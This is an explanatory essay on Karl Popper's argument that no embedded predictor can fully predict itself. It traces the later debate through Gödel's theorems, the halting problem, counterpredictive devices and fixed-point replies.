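# Popper's argument that no calculating machine can fully predict itself

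## What was Popper arguing against, and what would it mean for a machine to predict itself?

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no calculating machine could predict all of its own future states, even in a world that ran entirely on classical physics. He therefore rejected "scientific" determinism, the doctrine that a predictor inside the world could forecast any event to any desired precision.

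Popper (1902–1994) grew up in Vienna, spent the war years teaching in New Zealand, and from 1949 held a London chair in logic and scientific method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Most readers know him for falsifiability, the idea that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. But *Popper on Determinism* (1995) describes determinism as a dominating theme of his thought, connected to his defence of human freedom and of science as a rational enterprise. Oddly, he attacked determinism by disputing the claim that classical physics (Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's electromagnetism, even Einstein's relativity) implied it. Physicists commonly accepted that claim and said that quantum physics, which gives only probabilities for many events, had overthrown determinism.

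### From Laplace's demon to a physical predictor

The picture Popper had in mind comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1814 Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and can analyse all of it. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to this intelligence, and that it would see the future as plainly as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Newtonian mechanics makes the idea natural, because its equations give the later positions of all particles from the laws of force and each particle's position and velocity at one instant.

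Unlike any scientist, the demon stands outside the world, so its measurements disturb nothing and its own workings are not part of what it has to predict. It is also given the exact initial conditions, to infinitely many decimal places. Popper's predictor has none of these advantages, because it is a physical machine or a person that has to measure its initial conditions and calculate with moving parts. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, quotes the specification from Popper's book *The Open Universe* (1982): the predictor knows all the universal laws of physics, can carry out all the relevant mathematics and logic, is itself physical, and belongs to the system it is trying to predict.

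Popper argued that scientific determinism draws its authority from the success of science, so it has to be a claim about what suitably idealised scientists could do. This was his answer to the possible complaint that he had chosen a version of determinism that was easier to refute. He idealised the scientists fairly generously, allowing their instruments any degree of precision short of perfection.

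Popper also asked only for predictions of finite precision, fixed in advance. The predictor must then work out how accurately it has to measure the present to achieve that precision. Popper called this the principle of accountability. It prevents anyone from excusing a failed forecast by saying that the measurements turned out not to be good enough. Reviewing *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith agreed with Popper that this requirement cannot be met in general, because a vanishingly small difference at the start can grow into an indefinitely large one.

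Even when errors grow quickly, a predictor can calculate how precise its starting measurement must be to forecast a system's state at a stated time. Suppose errors double every day. A forecast for thirty days ahead, good to a millimetre, then needs a starting measurement good to about a millionth of a millionth of a metre. That is far smaller than an atom and hopeless in practice, but it is still a definite number. Questions that name no date are harder. Popper drew on a result by the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who studied motion on certain curved surfaces. Hadamard found paths that stay within a bounded region forever, with paths that run off to infinity lying arbitrarily close to them. No measurement of finite precision will settle which kind of path a particle is on. Popper therefore gave two definitions of scientific determinism. The basic one requires that we can predict the state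 of a system at a stated time, and the stronger one also requires that we can predict whether the system will ever reach a given state. Hadamard's result undermines only the stronger version, so Popper used self-prediction to argue against the basic one.

### Metaphysical and scientific determinism

Metaphysical determinism is the doctrine that the past and the laws of nature fix every future event, whether or not anyone could predict it. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write it as

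$$U_t = f_L(U_0)$$

where $U_0$ is the state of the whole universe at some starting time, $U_t$ its state at a later time, and $f_L$ a law-like function that assigns exactly one later state to each earlier one. The formula has no place in it for a knower. Maynard Smith compares the picture to a reel of film: the audience sees only the present frame, but the later frames are already on the reel.

Scientific determinism adds a claim about prediction to metaphysical determinism. It holds that a predictor inside the world could deduce any future event, to any precision fixed in advance, from the laws and measured initial conditions. Because this is a much stronger doctrine, refuting it does not refute metaphysical determinism. Popper accepted this. He thought that nobody could refute metaphysical determinism, though he argued against it on other grounds. Del Santo (2018), in *Karl Popper's Forgotten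 Role in the Quantum Debate*, reads metaphysical determinism as Popper's real target all along, and the scientific doctrine as a stand-in that was easier to disprove. How much refuting the scientific doctrine weakens the metaphysical one is a separate dispute.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* reports that Popper defined determinism in terms of predictability. It objects that either can hold without the other, and that for finite agents in the world the two have no logical connection at all. The report is accurate only for scientific determinism, since *The Open Universe* treats metaphysical determinism separately in its last chapter. Rummens and Cuypers draw a similar distinction. An external predictor, such as Laplace's demon, stands outside the universe and affects nothing in it. An embedded predictor, such as Popper's machine, is part of the universe, so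 its predictions are physical events with effects of their own.

Popper called Newton's theory "prima facie deterministic", meaning that anyone with a mathematically exact description of a closed system at one moment could use the theory to deduce its state at any later moment, to any finite precision. He chose the phrase to avoid prejudging whether any real determinism follows, and he had two reasons for thinking that it might not. The definition assumes an exact description, which no predictor inside the system will ever get. It also describes a theory, and people make theories. *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) treats this second point as central to his case: a prima facie deterministic theory does not justify the conclusion that the world is deterministic.

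Popper's own thesis in 1950 was bolder than this caution suggests. In a passage that Del Santo quotes, he wrote that classical physics could be indeterministic "in perhaps an even more fundamental sense" than quantum physics. Quantum theory predicts how often its unpredictable events will happen, but Popper thought that classical physics did not do even this for its own unpredictable events.

### What counts as self-prediction

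Let $s(t)$ be the physical state of a machine $C$ at time $t$, including its memory contents and anything on its printer. A prediction task consists of a future time $t_2$, a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and a deadline $t_1$ before $t_2$. $C$ predicts itself if it uses the laws of nature and a description of its own earlier state to produce, by $t_1$, a description of $s(t_2)$ that is correct to within $\varepsilon$.

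The deadline matters most, because a machine that finishes calculating its noon state at noon has recorded that state rather than predicted it. Rummens and Cuypers insist on a definite, finite gap between prediction and event for a related reason. Without one, a predictor could wait until the system it was studying had no time left to react, and then announce what that system was about to do. They were discussing one system predicting another, but the point also applies to a machine predicting itself.

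The tolerance must also be specified in advance, or "some state or other" would count as a prediction. On a digital machine it can be quite coarse. It only has to distinguish a 0 from a 1 in each memory cell, so the difficulty with self-prediction does not depend on infinite precision. The state includes the memory, and therefore whatever the machine has stored while predicting. Popper was most interested in states that contain the results of the machine's own calculations.

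Takács separates self-prediction, where an agent predicts itself, from cases where one agent predicts another. But Popper observed in 1950 that once a system gains information about its predictor, the system's behaviour starts to depend on the predictor's, and the two have to count as one system. The predictor then has to predict itself.

A machine can predict some of its own future. A computer whose program prints a 0 at noon can correctly print a message at 11:59 saying that it will do so. This message is a fixed point, a prediction that remains true after it has been made and has had its effects. Popper denied only that a machine could do this for every one of its states. He claimed that for each machine, there is something about its own future that it cannot predict in time. The order of the words matters, because a different machine might well predict what the first one missed. Rummens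 and Cuypers aim at a stronger result, a single event that no embedded predictor could get right. But they grant that the weaker claim is enough to refute the doctrine that embedded predictors can foresee everything, since scientific determinism covers any event and one exception makes it false.

### From a talk in 1948 to *The Open Universe*

Popper presented the argument on 15 November 1948 in a talk to the British Society for the History of Science. He took it to America in 1950, where he gave the William James Lectures at Harvard between February and April, according to the list of his papers at the Online Archive of California. He also read a paper to a seminar at Princeton, with Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr in the audience. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper called their coming the greatest compliment he had ever received. Einstein said a few words of agreement. Bohr argued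 that quantum physics had created a new situation with no counterpart in classical physics, and kept talking until only he and Popper were left.

Einstein's agreement is curious, since he was a determinist. Popper met him three times during the visit and tried to talk him out of determinism. Einstein's determinism was metaphysical. He saw the world as a four-dimensional block in which change is more or less an illusion, and Popper teased him by calling him Parmenides, after the Greek philosopher who denied that anything changes. Popper does not record exactly what Einstein agreed with at the seminar, but one can believe in a block universe and still accept that a machine inside it cannot predict everything.

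The full paper, "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics", appeared in two parts in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1950 (pages 117–133 and 173–195). Seven years later, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper used the result in a political argument against historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws that let us forecast where society is heading. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no scientific predictor, human or mechanical, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He concluded that nobody can scientifically forecast the course of history.

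Popper published the longest version of his argument only in 1982, in *The Open Universe*, the volume on determinism in his three-volume *Postscript*. He wrote the material for the *Postscript* while working on the English edition of his first book, *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, but it outgrew that book. Del Santo dates the main effort to 1951–56 and says that a preprint circulated among Popper's closest students and colleagues from 1957 at the latest.

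### Gödel's theorems and the halting problem

Popper also used the Princeton visit to ask the logician Kurt Gödel what his incompleteness theorems might mean for physics. Rummens and Cuypers count three arguments in the 1950 paper, only one of which relies on Gödel, so Takács overstates the theorems' role by presenting the whole case against self-prediction as a consequence of the first theorem. Still, the theorems and a closely related result in computing recur throughout the debate.

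The theorems concern formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules of inference, laid down so exactly that a mechanical procedure can check whether something is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it proves one or the other for every statement in its language. In the formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the results are roughly these:

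- **First theorem.** Any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete. Its language contains statements that the system can neither prove nor disprove.
- **Second theorem.** No such system can prove its own consistency.

Gödel found a way to code statements and proofs as numbers, so that arithmetic could express facts about proofs. He then built a statement $G$ that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of $G$. The argument is simplest if we assume that the system proves only truths. It then cannot prove $G$, because a proof of $G$ would make $G$ false. So $G$ is true, and the system cannot prove the negation of $G$ either, because that negation is false.

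Anyone can add $G$ to the axioms and prove it in one line, though the enlarged system will have its own truth that it cannot prove. The common reading of Gödel's theorem, that some truths are beyond all proof, is therefore wrong. Some useful theories are complete, including the standard elementary theory of the real numbers, so concluding that physics is incomplete because it uses mathematics needs some care. Popper did draw that conclusion in *Unended Quest*, but he added that such considerations show only "the essential incompleteness of our efforts" and do not prove the physical world undetermined.

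The relative from computing is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936–37. Some programs finish and stop, while others run forever. Is there a general method for telling which is which? Suppose there is, in the form of a program $H$. Given the text of any program $p$ and any input $x$, $H$ always finishes and correctly answers either "halts" or "runs forever". Then anyone could use $H$ to write a short program $D$:

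```
D(p):
    if H(p, p) answers "halts", loop forever
    if H(p, p) answers "runs forever", stop
```

$D$ takes the text of a program, uses $H$ to determine whether that program halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When $D$ is given its own text, it loops forever if $H$'s output is that $D$ halts, and it halts if $H$'s output is that $D$ runs forever. $H$ is wrong either way, so no such $H$ exists. This is a diagonal argument, which proves that a general procedure is impossible by constructing a case that uses the procedure's output and reverses it.

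The proof applies however fast $H$ is and however much memory it has, and $D$ is deterministic. For any particular $H$ that always gives an answer, $D$'s behavior is definite, and some other program could report it correctly. The proof rules out only a single method that works for every case.

Unlike Turing's machines, however, physical computers have limited memory. A deterministic computer with $n$ bits of memory and no outside input has only $2^n$ possible states, so after $2^n$ steps it has either stopped or repeated a state, in which case it will loop forever. An observer could therefore find out whether it ever stops by simulating it and counting the steps. But the simulation takes $n$ bits and the counter takes about $n$ more, so this method needs roughly twice the memory of the computer itself.

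## How did Popper argue that a predictor cannot predict itself?

A machine that predicts itself has to predict everything it stores and every step it takes, including the memory and steps it uses to make the prediction. Popper's 1950 paper gives three arguments against self-prediction, which Rummens and Cuypers distinguish in a footnote. One starts from the work a machine must do to describe its own act of describing, another borrows from Gödel, and the third is about what happens to a machine when it receives information about itself.

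### The regress of self-description

Popper took his illustration from Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy*, whose narrator tries to write the story of his life but lives it faster than he can write it. As Svozil retells it in *Physical Unknowables*, Shandy could publish two volumes a year, but they would cover far less of his life than the time he spent writing them, so he would fall further behind the longer he worked. Bertrand Russell had argued that a Shandy who needed a year to write up each day would still get to every day eventually if he lived forever. This doesn't help a predictor, which must describe each event before it happens.

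A predictor describing its own future must also describe its own act of describing. Svozil, in *Undecidability everywhere?*, states this as a regress in which predicting oneself completely requires predicting oneself predicting oneself completely, and so on without end. Endless regresses are sometimes harmless, since many infinite series have finite sums, so a numerical example helps show whether this one is.

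Suppose a machine starts at time 0 with a complete description of its own starting state and works through its own future one step at a time. Simulating one of its steps takes it $k$ steps. After $s$ seconds it has simulated only the first $s/k$ seconds of its run. With $k = 10$, it reaches second 100 of the simulation after 1,000 seconds. And what was the machine doing at second 100? It was simulating second 10, when it was simulating second 1. To describe its state at time $t_2$ by an earlier deadline $t_1$, the machine needs

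$$k\,t_2 \le t_1 < t_2,$$

which is possible only if $k$ is less than 1. With $k = 1$ the simulation keeps pace exactly, and delivers each state just as the machine enters it.

For some stretches, $k$ can be less than 1. A machine that is about to spend an hour counting to a billion can work out where it will end up without counting. The regress does not show that such shortcuts must run out, which leaves a gap in the argument. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns later filled part of this gap. They proved in 1965 that machines with more time can solve problems that they cannot solve with less, which means that no program can greatly abbreviate every computation.

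The best-known objection to the regress comes from the logician Stephen Kleene. His recursion theorem of 1938 says that for any computable procedure $f$, which takes a program's text and an input, there is a program $e$ whose output on every input $x$ is $f(e, x)$. In other words, a programmer can always write a program as if it had its own complete text to hand. The trick works in English too:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

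Anyone who follows this instruction prints the instruction itself without starting a regress. John von Neumann used a similar idea in his theory of self-reproducing automata, which carry a "blueprint" of themselves and build replicas from it. Svozil explains that this is not a contradiction because a finite description can contain a shorter name or code for itself, even though it cannot contain itself as a proper part.

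So a machine can contain its own text. That text stays the same throughout the run, but the state that Popper's predictor has to describe includes everything in memory and changes at every step. The machine can calculate any later state from the text and the starting state, but the calculation takes time, so the factor $k$ applies again. A one-line phrase such as "the state that program $e$ reaches after a trillion steps" is not a prediction, because it identifies exactly one state without specifying what any memory cell will contain.

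Memory also limits self-prediction. Maynard Smith wrote in the London Review of Books that he had rejected Laplace's argument partly because no calculator smaller than the universe could contain the necessary information. Similarly, a machine's memory cannot hold both a cell-by-cell description of itself and a working program, unless its contents are regular enough to compress. The claim that survives Kleene's objection is therefore the fairly specific one that a machine cannot get an explicit description of its whole future state ahead of time by simulating itself step by step.

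### The Gödelian argument

Pages 179–188 of the 1950 paper concern a machine's future answers to a mathematical question. In Rummens and Cuypers's summary, a computer tries to predict at time $t$ whether it will be able to determine, at a later time $t'$, whether the information it has by then is consistent. If that information forms a consistent system to which Gödel's second theorem applies, the machine will not find the answer at $t'$. Popper argued that the machine cannot establish at $t$ that it will fail.

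An inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, so a proof that a system will never prove some particular statement is also a proof that the system is consistent. A machine that could prove "I shall never reach an answer" would therefore have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

Rummens and Cuypers reply that the predictor need not consider the question, which is about mathematics, not physics. One can build a better predictor that answers mathematical questions with an error message, and this machine can predict that the message will appear.

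Popper partly answers this objection. He requires the predictor to be able to do all the relevant mathematics, and a machine that returned an error message whenever it met mathematics could not predict an eclipse. Limiting the error message to questions about the machine's own consistency does not solve the problem, because those can also be questions about physics. Svozil describes a model in which colliding billiard balls, moving by classical mechanics, can carry out any computation. Such a computer could work through the consequences of the predictor's information one after another and ring a bell if it found a contradiction. Whether the bell will ever ring is a question about physical events, so a predictor of physical events should not refuse to answer it.

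Whether the bell will ever ring is hard to predict because the question has no time limit. Whether it will ring by noon on Thursday is a much easier question, because an outside observer can simulate the balls up to then and look. Svozil makes the general point that a system's step-by-step evolution can be computable, while undecidability arises in questions about unbounded times.

No program can work out in general how long one must wait to know whether another program will ever stop. Among programs of a given length that eventually stop, the longest running time grows faster than any computable function of the length. If a computable function bounded that time, one could solve the halting problem by running each program up to the bound and checking whether it had stopped. A related quantity, the largest number of ones a simple Turing machine can print before stopping, gives some idea of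 the growth. Svozil reports that this maximum is 4, 6 and 13 for machines with two, three and four internal states. With eight states it is above $10^{44}$.

The Gödelian argument therefore works against the stronger version of scientific determinism, according to which one can predict whether a system will ever reach a given state. Hadamard's result had already refuted that version, but the Gödelian argument applies even when the predictor has an exact description of the starting state, though it requires a machine with unlimited memory. The argument fails against the basic version, where the task specifies a date, because a long enough simulation will show whether the machine has printed an answer by $t'$. If the machine has to run that simulation itself, it may well finish too late, but this is the earlier problem of time and doesn't depend on the Gödelian argument.

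### Information about oneself

Any prediction from physical laws has to start from a description of present conditions. In classical physics, one can treat the predictor as if it were separated from the system it studies by a "one-way membrane" (Popper's phrase, on page 129), which lets information through to the predictor but no disturbance back. This idealisation works when an astronomer observes a planet, because the astronomer can make the disturbance as small as he likes. It fails when a machine collects information about itself, because the machine is both the predictor and the system being studied. Storing the new information changes the machine's memory, which is part of the state that the information describes.

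If a machine's memory holds 100 entries and the machine adds the entry "this memory holds 100 entries", the memory then holds 101, so the new entry is false. If the machine adds a correction, the memory holds 102. *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera* (Baczyński, 1999) recounts a similar example from Popper's afterword to *The Open Universe*, in which a man draws a plan of the room he is sitting in and includes the plan itself. The plan is never complete, because it never shows the stroke he is making at that moment.

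But the machine with 100 entries could have written "101", counting the new entry in advance. Storing information changes the machine, and a machine that can calculate the change can allow for it. The result is a fixed point, a prediction that is still correct after the machine stores it. This is the strongest objection to the argument, and it means that disturbance alone is not enough to prove Popper's conclusion. He would have to add that some tasks have no fixed point, or that the machine cannot find it in time.

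Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", whether it helps to bring the event about or to prevent it. The name comes from the Greek myth in which Oedipus's parents abandon him because an oracle has foretold that he will kill his father, and so he fails to recognise his father when he meets and kills him. The article *Popper e o “Efeito Édipo”* gives an economic example. A published forecast that inflation will rise can lead firms to raise their prices in self-defence, which helps to make inflation rise. Other forecasts tend to prevent what they foretell. Only this second kind of effect is a problem for a predictor, because the first kind helps it to be right.

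Takács defends the impossibility of self-prediction with a human example, adapted from a 1967 lecture by the brain scientist Donald MacKay. In the example, Peter's brain is as mechanical as clockwork, and a computer with complete data on it calculates a decision he will make later. Reading the result on a monitor changes Peter's brain, so the original data no longer describe it, and a new calculation from the new data may give a different decision. If Peter reads that result too, his brain changes again and the same problem arises.

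The argument depends on an unjustified assumption that any change in Peter's brain threatens the prediction. If he reads that he will have lunch at one, he will probably still do so. And if the original data cover the monitor as well as Peter, the calculation already includes his reading of the result. The case shows that a self-prediction can make itself false, but not that every self-prediction does.

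Rummens and Cuypers say that Popper "seems to admit", on page 193, that his arguments are not fully convincing. They set aside the regress and the argument from self-information because both concern limits on what a predictor can store and calculate, and they want a result that holds even for a predictor with unlimited powers. This is a reason to look for a stronger argument, but it does not defend scientific determinism against Popper's arguments, because the predictors in that doctrine are finite physical machines.

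### The perfect predictor of 1982

In section 22 of *The Open Universe*, Popper conceded much more to the determinist. Baczyński describes the predictor there as a perfect embodiment of a deterministic theory, and the proof relies on timing instead of undecidable statements.

Popper's argument assumes a predictor that always answers a properly specified task correctly but takes some time to do so. Two identical predictors, A and B, start at the same moment in the same state, and each must describe the state the other will be in when the other finishes its answer. Because both are deterministic and receive matching inputs, they go through the same states at the same times. A therefore finishes describing B just as B enters the state described, which is too late for a prediction. A faster design does not help, because both machines would then finish sooner. Since A and B are always in the same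 state, A's description of B also describes A, and it comes too late to predict A as well.

Stated this way, the result can look like a truism, since nobody can finish a calculation before finishing it. If a machine is asked which digit it will print first, 0 or 1, whichever it prints will be correct, but the answer will come no earlier than the event. The truism is enough for Popper's argument, because scientific determinism was the view that a predictor could foresee any event before it happened.

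The twin machines also help address a gap in the 1950 version. Baczyński quotes the doctrine that Popper attacked there: for every prediction task, it is possible to construct a predictor that carries it out. A machine's failure to predict itself does not refute this, because some other machine might be able to predict it. The proof shows that identical machines A and B cannot do this for each other. If A is faster, it may be able to predict B, but then something else has to predict A.

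Popper answered by counting all the cooperating machines as one. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he had already said that his proof applied to predictors of any complexity, including "societies" of interacting predictors. A society cannot obtain its joint results in advance, just as A cannot obtain its own. The determinist therefore can't get around the argument by adding more machines, though the argument still doesn't identify a single event that every possible predictor would fail to predict.

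### From machines to the growth of knowledge

The book discusses the growth of knowledge in sections 20 and 21, before the proof about machines. In Baczyński's account, Popper argues informally that if we could find out today what science will have achieved in a thousand years, we would already have those achievements, so they would not be future ones. By growth he meant the acceptance of theories that people now reject or have never heard of, even if the ideas themselves are not new.

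The definition in terms of acceptance matters because one can write down a theory long before anyone has reason to believe it, so having the text of a future theory is not the same as having future knowledge. But if a scientist can now show that a theory will pass its tests, he already has grounds for accepting it. The argument is weaker when one person predicts another's beliefs, since a teacher can often predict what a class will know by June. The argument also allows someone to predict that an answer will come without predicting what it is, as when an astronomer says that next year's telescope will settle the distance to a star. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* points out that Popper did not regard his short 1957 argument as a logical proof. He relied on the work about predictors for that.

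Section 23 then extends the argument from knowledge to the physical world. A scientist who cannot predict what he will know tomorrow cannot predict everything he will do tomorrow, and what he does changes his surroundings. Likewise, a predictor that cannot foresee its own results cannot foresee all its effects on its surroundings. It can predict those surroundings only at a level of precision too coarse for those effects to matter. Popper concluded that for every predictor that interacts strongly with its surroundings, there are events it cannot predict as precisely as one might choose.

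The philosopher Anthony O'Hear, whose criticisms Baczyński reports, objected that Popper's argument concerns a very special kind of knowledge, knowledge about one's own knowledge. The argument does not limit what a predictor can find out about the rest of the world. This objection is fair for a predictor watching a distant planet, but less fair for one whose calculations steer a rocket towards it, because the rocket's path then depends on results the predictor does not yet have.

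The philosopher W. B. Gallie pointed out that after an event, we can still see that a full enough description of the earlier state entailed it. Popper agreed, and replied that he was arguing only against the claim that we can improve our predictions as much as we like.

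## Does the failure of self-prediction refute determinism?

Scientific determinism is the view that predictors inside the world can predict any event. Popper concludes that it is false because every predictor, even a society of cooperating machines counted as a single predictor, has future states that it cannot predict in time.

The failure of self-prediction does not refute metaphysical determinism. A world containing only the twin machines from *The Open Universe* would be deterministic, because each state of the pair would fix the next. Yet machine A still could not describe machine B's state in time, so no machine in that world could predict everything. An event that nobody inside a world can predict may therefore still be fixed by what came before. Popper's proof even relies on determinism, since identical machines stay in step only if the laws allow only one course of events.

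Popper rejected metaphysical determinism for other reasons. He told Einstein that people experience change, and that if change were an illusion, the illusion would still have to change. He also thought that determinism undermines itself, because it implies that physical causes, rather than good arguments, make determinists believe it.

Popper hoped that refuting scientific determinism would deprive metaphysical determinism of the prestige it borrowed from the scientific doctrine, but the refutation does so only in part. A correct eclipse table is evidence for Newton's equations, and in ordinary cases those equations assign one later state to each earlier one, whether or not anyone calculates it. Someone who believes in metaphysical determinism for that reason still has that reason when a machine fails to predict itself.

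Popper could also answer the complaint that he had built predictability into determinism by pointing to physicists' own usage. Takács quotes Popper's remark that Heisenberg, in arguing against determinism, had assumed that "determinism entails predictability from within, with any desired degree of precision". Takács goes further and recommends that we take determinism to mean predictability. Popper's reply works against anyone who rejects determinism because we cannot measure a particle's position and velocity exactly, since that person should find a classical machine's failure to predict itself just as damaging to determinism. It doesn't work against a physicist who rejects determinism because the quantum laws give only probabilities. Determinism doesn't guarantee predictability in quantum theory either, since nobody can use David Bohm's deterministic version of 1952 to predict individual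 outcomes exactly.

### The two-lamp device

Later writers mostly replaced Popper's proofs with a device that anyone could build. In the version that Takács adapts from the philosopher Richard Holton, a box has a red lamp and a blue lamp, and exactly one will light at noon. The predictor knows the wiring, the laws of physics and the state of the world, and has all the computing power it could need. At 11:59 it must press a red or a blue button to predict which lamp will light. At noon, a small circuit lights the other lamp.

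$P$ stands for the button and $A$ for the lamp, with 0 for red and 1 for blue. A correct prediction requires $P = A$, but the wiring makes $A = 1 - P$. Together these give $P = 1 - P$, so $P$ would have to be one half, and neither button has that value. Rummens and Cuypers write the same result as $P = \text{not-}P$.

The outcome at noon is still determined. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that a predictor makes a default prediction, say red, when it finds no solution. The blue lamp then lights, and anyone, including the predictor, could have worked this out in advance. But the predictor cannot use this result to make a correct prediction, because pressing blue would light the red lamp.

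The counterpredictive device doesn't depend on Gödel's theorems or on a machine that describes its own memory, and making the predictor faster doesn't help against it. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, points out that any system that computes a two-valued function can serve as such a device, and that Newton's laws plainly allow someone to build one on a tabletop.

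Rummens and Cuypers intend the box to produce a single event that no predictor inside the universe could predict. But suppose a bystander who knows the predictor's default writes "blue" on a slip of paper at 11:59 and seals it in an envelope. She is also inside the universe, and her prediction is correct. Wiring the box to her as well would not help much, because if the two predictors press different buttons, one of them must be correct.

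For any predictor, one can build a gadget that takes its prediction as input and does the opposite. This shows that no single predictor can predict everything, but it leaves open whether every event can be predicted by some predictor or other. Popper's argument about societies of predictors at least addresses that possibility, so the gadget argument, though simpler, does not fully replace his.

### Scriven, computing speed and MacKay

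The philosopher Michael Scriven, whose 1965 paper set off much of this debate, gave a version without the button. His chooser has the same information and calculating ability as the predictor, works out the prediction independently, and does the opposite. Scriven inferred that the information must imply either a false prediction or none, and he called this an essential unpredictability in human behaviour.

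Rummens and Cuypers point out that the failure of self-prediction does not refute determinism, because what a body of information implies is a matter of logic, whereas the predictor's deducing it is a physical process. In a deterministic world, a full enough description of the starting conditions implies what the chooser will do, even if the predictor cannot announce it correctly. The problem is not specific to humans, since a box of wires behaves in the same way. Rummens and Cuypers also deny that freedom requires unpredictability. If someone correctly predicts that you will help your neighbour fix a shed tomorrow, and you see no reason not to, your choice is no less free.

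David Lewis and his co-author Richardson objected in 1966 that Scriven had ignored computing speed. In Scriven's set-up, the predictor has to work through the chooser's calculation, which includes working through the predictor's, so each would have to finish before the other. If the chooser runs out of time, it has no prediction to defy, and the predictor may well succeed. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one can always stipulate a faster chooser, which is enough to show that no predictor succeeds every time. Ismael notes that the button makes the issue irrelevant, because the circuit only has to read the prediction, not calculate it. The objection therefore works against Scriven's version but not against the two lamps.

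Donald MacKay concluded instead from such cases that a choice is "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it, even if the brain is deterministic. According to Rummens and Cuypers, he counted a prediction as true only if it would remain true whether or not the person heard or believed it. P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans answered in the early 1970s that this standard assumes what MacKay had to prove. They seem to be right, since "Your friends will surprise you on Friday" can be true today even though telling you would make it false.

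### Predictors inside and outside the universe

Why should a predictor inside the universe fail where Laplace's demon succeeds? Rummens and Cuypers answer by counting equations. In a deterministic universe, the starting state $U_0$ fixes both the prediction and the action, through two law-like functions $g$ and $h$. An external predictor then adds its own prediction, $P^*$:

$$P = g(U_0), \qquad A = h(U_0), \qquad P^* = A.$$

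These are three equations for three unknowns, so the demon can always choose $P^*$ to fit. An embedded predictor has no $P^*$. It needs

$$P = g(U_0), \qquad A = h(U_0), \qquad P = A,$$

which is three equations for two unknowns. The laws have already settled $P$ and $A$, and whether they match depends on the details of the case. Such a system of equations is overdetermined: it may have a solution, but nothing guarantees one.

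The trouble is most acute when the action depends on the prediction, so that $A = f(P)$ for some function $f$. A correct prediction then has to satisfy

$$P = f(P),$$

which makes it a fixed point. Rummens and Cuypers contrast the contrary box with an obedient one, which lights whichever lamp the predictor names. For the obedient box $f(P)$ is simply $P$, and both predictions are correct.

They regard solvable cases like this as exceptional, but for a box with two buttons and two lamps, the unsolvable case seems to be the exception. Such a box can be wired in only four ways. The box that always lights red and the box that always lights blue each allow one correct prediction, the obedient box allows two, and the contrary box allows none.

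Fixed points are also common when the outcome can vary by degrees. The lamps could be replaced with a dimmer that reads a predicted brightness between 0 and 100 and sets the bulb to 100 minus that number. High predictions then produce a dim light and low predictions a bright one, but a prediction of 50 is correct. Similarly, a published forecast of $p$ per cent for a candidate might produce a vote of $72 - p/5$ per cent, because supporters of a likely winner stay at home. A forecast of 70 would produce a vote of 58, and a forecast of 50 would produce 62, but a forecast of 60 would be correct. A continuous function from a closed interval into itself always has a fixed point, so a device can defeat every prediction on such a scale only if its response jumps somewhere.

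Rummens and Cuypers are more convincing about a case from Alvin Goldman, who imagined a person reading a complete and correct book of his own life, including his future, without falsifying any of it. They grant that such a book is possible, though the reader would have to go along with every sentence, and they call it a "quirky exception".

In *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, Syrakos (2024) uses a row of dominoes to show what would happen if a computer tried to predict a contrary system by simulating it. The last domino will fall unless a heavy block props it up. The computer must record its prediction by moving the block with a mechanical arm. If it predicts that the domino will fall, it must put the block where it props the domino up, and if it predicts that the domino will stand, it must put the block out of the way. The computer simulates the whole room, including itself,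 one moment at a time. The simulation stalls at the moment when the arm moves, because the movement depends on a prediction that the computer has not yet reached.

The machine can start from a guess. If it assumes that the domino falls, the simulated arm props the domino up, so the calculation gives "stands". Starting again from "stands" gives "falls", and the calculation alternates between the two forever. If the arm were instead set up to make the prediction come true, the first guess would have been correct.

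### Is the root of the problem logical or physical?

In a 2023 paper that Takács describes in some detail, Victor Gijsbers argues that a predictor outside the universe would face the same paradox. A disembodied demon still needs a procedure for getting from the starting state and the laws to a prediction. If a box inside the universe can run the same procedure, it can find out the demon's prediction and do the opposite, with no button and no contact between them. Gijsbers traces the paradox to Turing's proof about the halting problem, in which a program runs a supposed halting-tester on itself and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts. In his view, the paradox therefore arises even if the prediction is never revealed and the predictor is not physical.

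Rummens and Cuypers had argued that no box could defy an external predictor. They reasoned that the demon's prediction is not an event in the universe, so the box could learn it only by working out its own action. Defying the prediction would then require the box to do the opposite of what it does. Rummens rejected the appeal to Turing in a 2024 reply. According to Takács, he considers it an artificial mathematical construction with no bearing on physical agents, and insists that a prediction is a physical thing, such as a record in a computer's memory or a brain state.

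Much of this disagreement is about time. Suppose the box runs the demon's procedure on its own circuits and gets the result "red" at 11:50. The box then lights blue at noon, so the procedure was wrong. A procedure that is never wrong therefore cannot finish on the box before noon, but it may still finish elsewhere. A demon with more time or faster circuits can simulate the box step by step, find that the box's own calculation is still running at noon, and see which lamp the box lights in that case.

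So Gijsbers is right that being non-physical is no advantage in itself. A demon that could take no more steps than the box would fail just as an embedded predictor does. But Rummens and Cuypers's demon has unlimited calculating power, so it can predict any event at a specified time, provided the laws are computable. Syrakos makes the same objection to the appeal to Turing. The halting problem concerns questions without a time limit, whereas the prediction about the two lamps concerns what happens at noon.

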